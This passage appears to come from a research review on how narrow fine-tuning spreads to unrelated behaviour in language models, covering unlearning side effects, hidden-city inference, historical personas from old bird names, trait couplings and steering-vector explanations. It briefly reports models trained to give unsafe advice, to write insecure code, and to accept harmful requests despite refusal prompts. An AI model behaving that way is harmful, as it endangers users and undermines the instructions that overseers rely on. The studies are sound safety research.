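Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *RippleBench*, found a different pattern when they studied unlearning, which means training a model to lose a chosen body of knowledge. They started from 584 topics related to biological weapons. For each topic, they retrieved up to 1,000 Wikipedia articles, ranked by similarity to the topic. A language model then wrote 352,961 multiple-choice questions about the articles. They used these questions to test versions of Llama 3 8B produced by eight unlearning methods.

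Accuracy fell most on topics close to the target and, with most methods, recovered as the topics became less similar. Two methods, TAR and GradDiff, caused large losses however distant the topic, much as in FACTPROP. Accuracy fell far more on questions from the original biological weapons test than on new questions about the same or neighbouring topics, which suggests that the methods partly suppress particular wordings instead of removing the knowledge behind them.

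The researchers tried two of the methods on other models, and each method's curves were nearly the same across model families. They conclude that the pattern of damage depends mainly on the method. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, a single training recipe gave flip rates that ranged from 21% to 52% across models.

Some of the contrast with FACTPROP may come from the question format. A model that no longer produces an answer on its own may still recognise it among four options, so multiple-choice questions can miss losses that Zhang's exact-match scoring counts. But differences in scoring can't easily explain why damage fades in one study and persists in the other.

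The two studies also measure distance differently. Rinberg and colleagues use similarity of meaning, and human judges largely agreed with their ranking when one topic was very close to the target and the other far away. FACTPROP counts the links between facts in the graph. "United States" is the answer to about 17,000 of these facts, and any two of them are one link apart, even if one concerns a software company and the other a river. A path through such an entity can reach almost any part of the graph in a step or two. Facts five links from the changed one may therefore be as related to it as facts two links away. If so, the flip rate would level off even if damage fades with distance in meaning.

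## An unnamed city, old bird names and favourite teams

Zhang and colleagues started with one false answer and counted the other errors. A model's answers can also change a lot even when every training example is accurate or harmless. This can happen when the examples all follow from a fact that none of them states, such as a city's location. It might also happen when the examples correlate with something else, as favourite sports teams do with a region's politics.

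### Locating City 50337

In *Taken out of context*, the training texts at least described what each chatbot does. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, asked whether a model can work out a fact that its training texts only hint at:

1. They chose five famous cities (Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos) and gave each a random code name, such as City 50337 for Paris. The system prompt said that the codes stood for real cities.
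2. They wrote 25,225 examples, 5,045 per hidden city, almost all giving its distance or compass direction from a known city at least 2,000 km away. They added an error of up to 200 km to each distance.
3. They fine-tuned ten copies of GPT-3.5, each with different codes, for one pass through the data.
4. They asked which city a code stood for, which country it was in and what people eat there. The training data contained no such questions.

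In principle, the distances are enough to locate the city. One example gives City 50337 as about 11,800 km from Santiago, which places it on a circle around Santiago. A second distance usually narrows this to two points, and a third determines which is correct.

The fine-tuned models named the right city 56% of the time. On multiple-choice questions about food, where the four wrong dishes came from nearby countries, they gave the right dish a probability of 57%, compared with 20% for random guessing.

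For open questions, the researchers used as a baseline how often a fine-tuned model gave the right name when the prompt contained a random code. The original GPT-3.5 would have been too easy to beat, because it mostly refuses to name a city for a code it has never seen. Averaged over the five cities, the random-code baseline can't go much above 20%, even for a model that has learned to answer only with those five names. The models' answers therefore depended on the code, and a general tendency to say "Paris" can't explain them.

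Putting up to 200 examples in the prompt worked no better than the baseline, although prompting beats fine-tuning in many of the experiments on reversal and syllogisms. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the models saw far fewer examples in the prompt than in training and couldn't write out their reasoning. But the result suggests that the models combined the distances during training rather than by recalling examples when asked.

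Another task shows more directly that models combine many examples. Each example gave the result of one flip of a coin that landed on its favoured side either 70% or 80% of the time. Telling these biases apart with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips. When asked about the bias, every model gave 0.8 a higher probability than 0.7, but the preference was stronger in models trained on the 0.8 coins. This difference was enough to classify 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models correctly, so the models had learned the bias even though their top answer didn't show it.

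The 56% figure comes from favourable cases. Treutlein and colleagues chose famous cities because, when the hidden city was Ankara, models concluded that it was Istanbul, even if the training data included distances to nearby Turkish cities. Ankara and Istanbul are about 350 km apart, and the models' distance estimates for the five famous cities were off by 283 km on average, so a person with equally imprecise evidence might also guess the better-known city. The models' answer is still a false inference from new facts, the kind of hallucination that Huang and colleagues measure.

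### Answers from another century

The shared cause can also be a historical period. Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, trained models on outdated names for birds. Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, summarises their finding that a model trained to give nineteenth-century bird names acts as if it came from the nineteenth century in general. The list of birds doesn't include a date, but people used all the names in that period.

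The natural control is a model trained in the same way on the modern names of the same birds. If that model also answered as if it were in the past, the old names couldn't be the reason.

In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) measured the same kind of shift with different training data. They used automated search to produce sets of about 150 question-and-answer pairs that change a model's behaviour on unrelated prompts. One of their eight target behaviours was answering like a person from the nineteenth century or another historical period. They tested it with 81 prompts, nine about the year and the rest about the present day, such as where most people buy their food.

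Before training, Qwen3-1.7B never answered this way. The effect of the datasets wasn't limited to this small model. Of those that produced the persona in it, 85% also did so in all five of the other Llama and Qwen models tested. The figure for all eight behaviours together was 72%.

The researchers selected datasets for having the effect, so these results can't show how often ordinary training data does the same. The threshold was also low, because a dataset counted as carrying over if it raised the behaviour significantly above the model's usual rate, and the resulting rates were often modest. Some datasets didn't reproduce their effect when the researchers trained on them again. Ye and colleagues say Betley and colleagues had seen the same problem.

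A model can also take on the style of a period without its beliefs. *Domain Adaptation and Reasoning Frameworks in Language Models* (2026) describes models fine-tuned on premodern astronomy. One became more speculative and hedged, like a scholastic author, but the share of its continuations that put the Earth at the centre fell from 3.3% to 1.9%. In Qwen, premodern styles of explanation rose from about 31% to 65% of continuations, and Earth-centred claims rose from about 8% to 14–16%. A test for a historical persona should therefore score style and factual claims separately, since only the claims can be hallucinations.

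### Southern and coastal teams

Terry tested a correlation instead of a shared cause. In the United States, the South leans conservative and many coastal states lean liberal. If a model picks up such associations, training it to support Southern teams should make its politics more conservative, and training it to support coastal teams should make them more liberal.

Terry trained two copies of Qwen2.5-32B on a single question, "What's your favorite sports team?", using 99 Southern answers for one copy and 98 coastal answers for the other. Terry then asked the original model and both copies nine questions fixed in advance, such as how much they supported gay marriage on a scale from 0 to 9, and recorded the probability each model gave to each digit.

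The predicted shift didn't appear. The two fine-tuned models gave similar answers to most questions, and neither leaned clearly left or right. Their answers showed more support for the right to bear arms than the original's did, but also showed support for abortion. Fine-tuning instead made the answers less consistent. On eight of the nine questions, the original put at least 95% of its probability on a single digit, while the fine-tuned models spread theirs over several. For support for gay marriage, both occasionally gave a rating of 1, where the original almost always gave a 9.

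Terry suggests that the models may have learned to voice opinions, which the original model tends to deny having, or that training made them less coherent. Another possible explanation is that they learned to spread probability over many answers. They saw the same question nearly a hundred times with a different answer each time, and spreading probability is the best way to reduce error on such data. If they did the same on other questions about their preferences, they would give the scattered ratings that Terry found. Training a third copy to name one team every time, and a fourth to name a hundred favourite foods, would help to tell these explanations apart.

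The prediction was also a long shot. A favourite team is weak evidence about one person's politics, and several Southern states have a coast.

Models do apply a correlation in their own answers when their training texts make it explicit. In *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) invented characters with two unrelated traits, such as a love of owls and a love of acacia trees. They trained models on 1,000 documents about a character, mixed with ordinary web text, and then on questions and answers that showed only the first trait. Afterwards the second trait appeared in 23% to 93% of relevant answers, depending on the character and the model, but it never appeared without the documents.

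The effect was also specific. When the researchers trained Qwen on a love of cats or eagles instead of owls, or made similar swaps for the other characters, the second trait appeared in at most 10% of answers. The links could also form chains. When one set of documents paired traits A and B and another paired B and C, training on A brought out C in 64% to 100% of answers, although no document mentioned A and C together.

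This resembles the inference from paired facts that Huang and colleagues studied, but with a character's traits instead of a person's city and programming language. It differs from Terry's experiment in that the documents linked the traits much more closely than ordinary text links teams and politics, and the second round of training gave consistent answers. It's hard to say which difference mattered more.

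### One direction added to the representations

Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, propose a simpler account of such wide shifts. What a LoRA adapter adds to a layer's output can in general point in a different direction for every token. The researchers trained adapters on single layers of Gemma 3 12B and compared the additions at 20 tokens of a training example and 20 tokens of an unrelated passage about Admiral Nelson. Almost all of them lay along the same line. The adapter seemed to be doing little more than adding one fixed vector v to the layer's output h:

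h′ = h + v

They checked this by replacing the adapter with a single vector, either extracted from the adapter or trained directly. In one task, a model trained to choose safe options over risky ones could then describe itself as cautious. The words closest to the vector for this task included "cautious" and "lowering". A general push towards caution would change both the choices and the self-description, so the model wouldn't need to infer from its own behaviour that it is cautious.

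| Case | Can one added vector reproduce it? |
|---|---|
| Preferring risky or safe options | Yes, about as well as the adapter |
| Describing a hidden function, such as 3x + 2 | Yes, when added at the function's code name |
| Naming a hidden city, such as Tokyo | Partly, in a few middle layers, when added at the city's code name |
| Old bird names, favourite teams | Not tested |

The city is the weakest of the tested cases because adapters on all layers barely learned to identify it, so there was little inference to explain. The trained vectors hardly resembled the obvious candidate, which is the representation of the real thing minus that of its code name, and new training runs produced quite different vectors.

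For the city, a fixed vector and an inference are compatible explanations. Only the distances taken together determine which city a code name refers to. During training, gradient descent uses them to find a vector that makes the code name behave like Tokyo. The vector stores the result, and the model's older knowledge supplies facts such as the local food. Treutlein's models also learned five cities at once. A single vector added to every prompt couldn't make one code mean Paris and another mean Lagos, so those models needed at least a different vector for each code.

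*Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) extended the account to a model trained to write insecure code. The model correctly described its code as insecure in 85% of its answers with an adapter, 76% with a vector extracted from the adapter, and 87% with a vector trained directly. The adapter had rank 1 and could only add vectors along one line, so the informative result is that a constant amount of this vector worked nearly as well as an amount that varied with the input. The vectors for insecure code and for risky choices were almost perpendicular, which is evidence against a single direction for self-knowledge.

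Narrow training often seems to push a model's representations in a constant direction, whatever the input. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 fine-tuned models, including some trained on the false cake advice. The average change in their representations over the first few tokens of random web text was often enough to reveal what they had been trained on. Mixing unrelated text into the training data removed most of this trace.

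But a fixed vector doesn't reproduce everything that fine-tuning does. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained models to give unsafe advice on one topic and measured how often they gave it on others. Across models and training settings, the two rates roughly followed

Φ⁻¹(rate on the new topic) ≈ α + β · Φ⁻¹(rate on the trained topic)

where Φ⁻¹ turns a share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. The slope β shows how readily the behaviour spreads. For medical and do-it-yourself advice, it was 0.63 when the researchers trained only the first three layers and 0.37 when they trained only the last three. To see what this means, suppose unsafe advice rises from 50% to 84% on the trained topic and starts at 16% on the new one. With the steeper slope it reaches about 36% there, and with the shallower one about 26%. When the researchers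 added vectors instead of training layers, the slope no longer fell with depth.

So which account fits the bird names? A constant push towards old-fashioned text would produce old names and old answers to everything else, without any conclusion about the date. Three experiments could help to distinguish this from an inference:

- **Removing the push.** Subtract the average change in representations from the trained model. If it still gives the old bird names but answers other questions normally, the push was responsible for the spread.
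- **Diluting it.** Mix modern text into the training data until the trace disappears from unrelated text. If the historical answers survive, a constant push can't explain them.
- **Explaining the names away.** State in the training data that the names come from an old museum catalogue that someone is copying today. A model that infers why the names are old should no longer conclude that it is living in the past, while a push learned from the names themselves should remain. A control set would need equally modern text without the explanation, since modern text alone could weaken the push.

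### Confabulation, role-play or changed belief

Confabulation is a poor name for a model's fluent but false answer that it is living in 1870, because the model had information about the modern world before fine-tuning and so had no gap to fill. If it then makes up an employer and a house in Manchester, those details are confabulated. Many wrong guesses about a hidden city are also confabulated, because the model has some evidence about the city but answers with unwarranted certainty.

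Role-play is more plausible, because models can already imitate writing from the past. According to *Chronologic* (2026), when someone asks GPT-6 to write a text from 1884, a judge usually dates the result to within four years. Training on old names may only have to select a character that the model could already play. Once Hahm's models had read about the characters, an instruction to show the first trait was enough to make the second appear in 45% to 56% of answers.

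Ordinary role-play ends when the user withdraws the request for it, but fine-tuning may make a new behaviour the model's default. To study when this happens, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, trained 120 models on four behaviours, such as mentioning goblins, each under one of 15 system prompts. Behaviours learned under a prompt like "You are a helpful assistant" tended to spread to other prompts, while those learned under more unusual personas tended not to. The further a prompt moved the model's representations from their default before training, the less the behaviour spread, with average correlations of 0.72 in Qwen3-4B and 0.59 in Llama 3.1 8B. Training on bird names with an ordinary prompt should therefore be especially likely to change how the model answers elsewhere.

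Instructions only partly override such a default. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to accept harmful requests, and it accepted all of them. A system prompt telling it to refuse reduced the acceptance rate to 26.2%, compared with zero for the model before this training. One could likewise tell the bird-name model today's date and ask it to answer as a modern assistant. If it still sometimes answered as if it were in the past, it would be hard to argue that it was playing a role for the user's benefit.

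It wouldn't yet meet Slocum and colleagues' criteria for belief, such as keeping to the claim when challenged. Terry's follow-up questions are a small step towards testing that. Asked to explain a rating of 1 for gay marriage, the Southern model sometimes defended it, sometimes said it should have answered 9, and sometimes called marriage equality a basic human right. The rating therefore doesn't seem to reflect a settled view. But the fine-tuned models' explanations were about as confused for ratings that matched the original model's, so the test may mainly show that training had damaged their ability to explain their answers.

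For the historical persona, the evidence fits a change in the model's default role better than a change in its picture of the world. Ye's prompts are mostly about the model's own situation and the present day, and a new role is enough to change those answers. In the astronomy experiments, claims about the cosmos changed less than style. A sharper test would avoid addressing the model as a character. For example, a model that denies in conversation that anyone has walked on the Moon could be given an encyclopedia entry on the Apollo programme to complete. If it completes the entry correctly, it still has the fact, and the training has changed the role it answers in. If it gets the entry wrong too, it has either lost the fact or stopped treating it as true.
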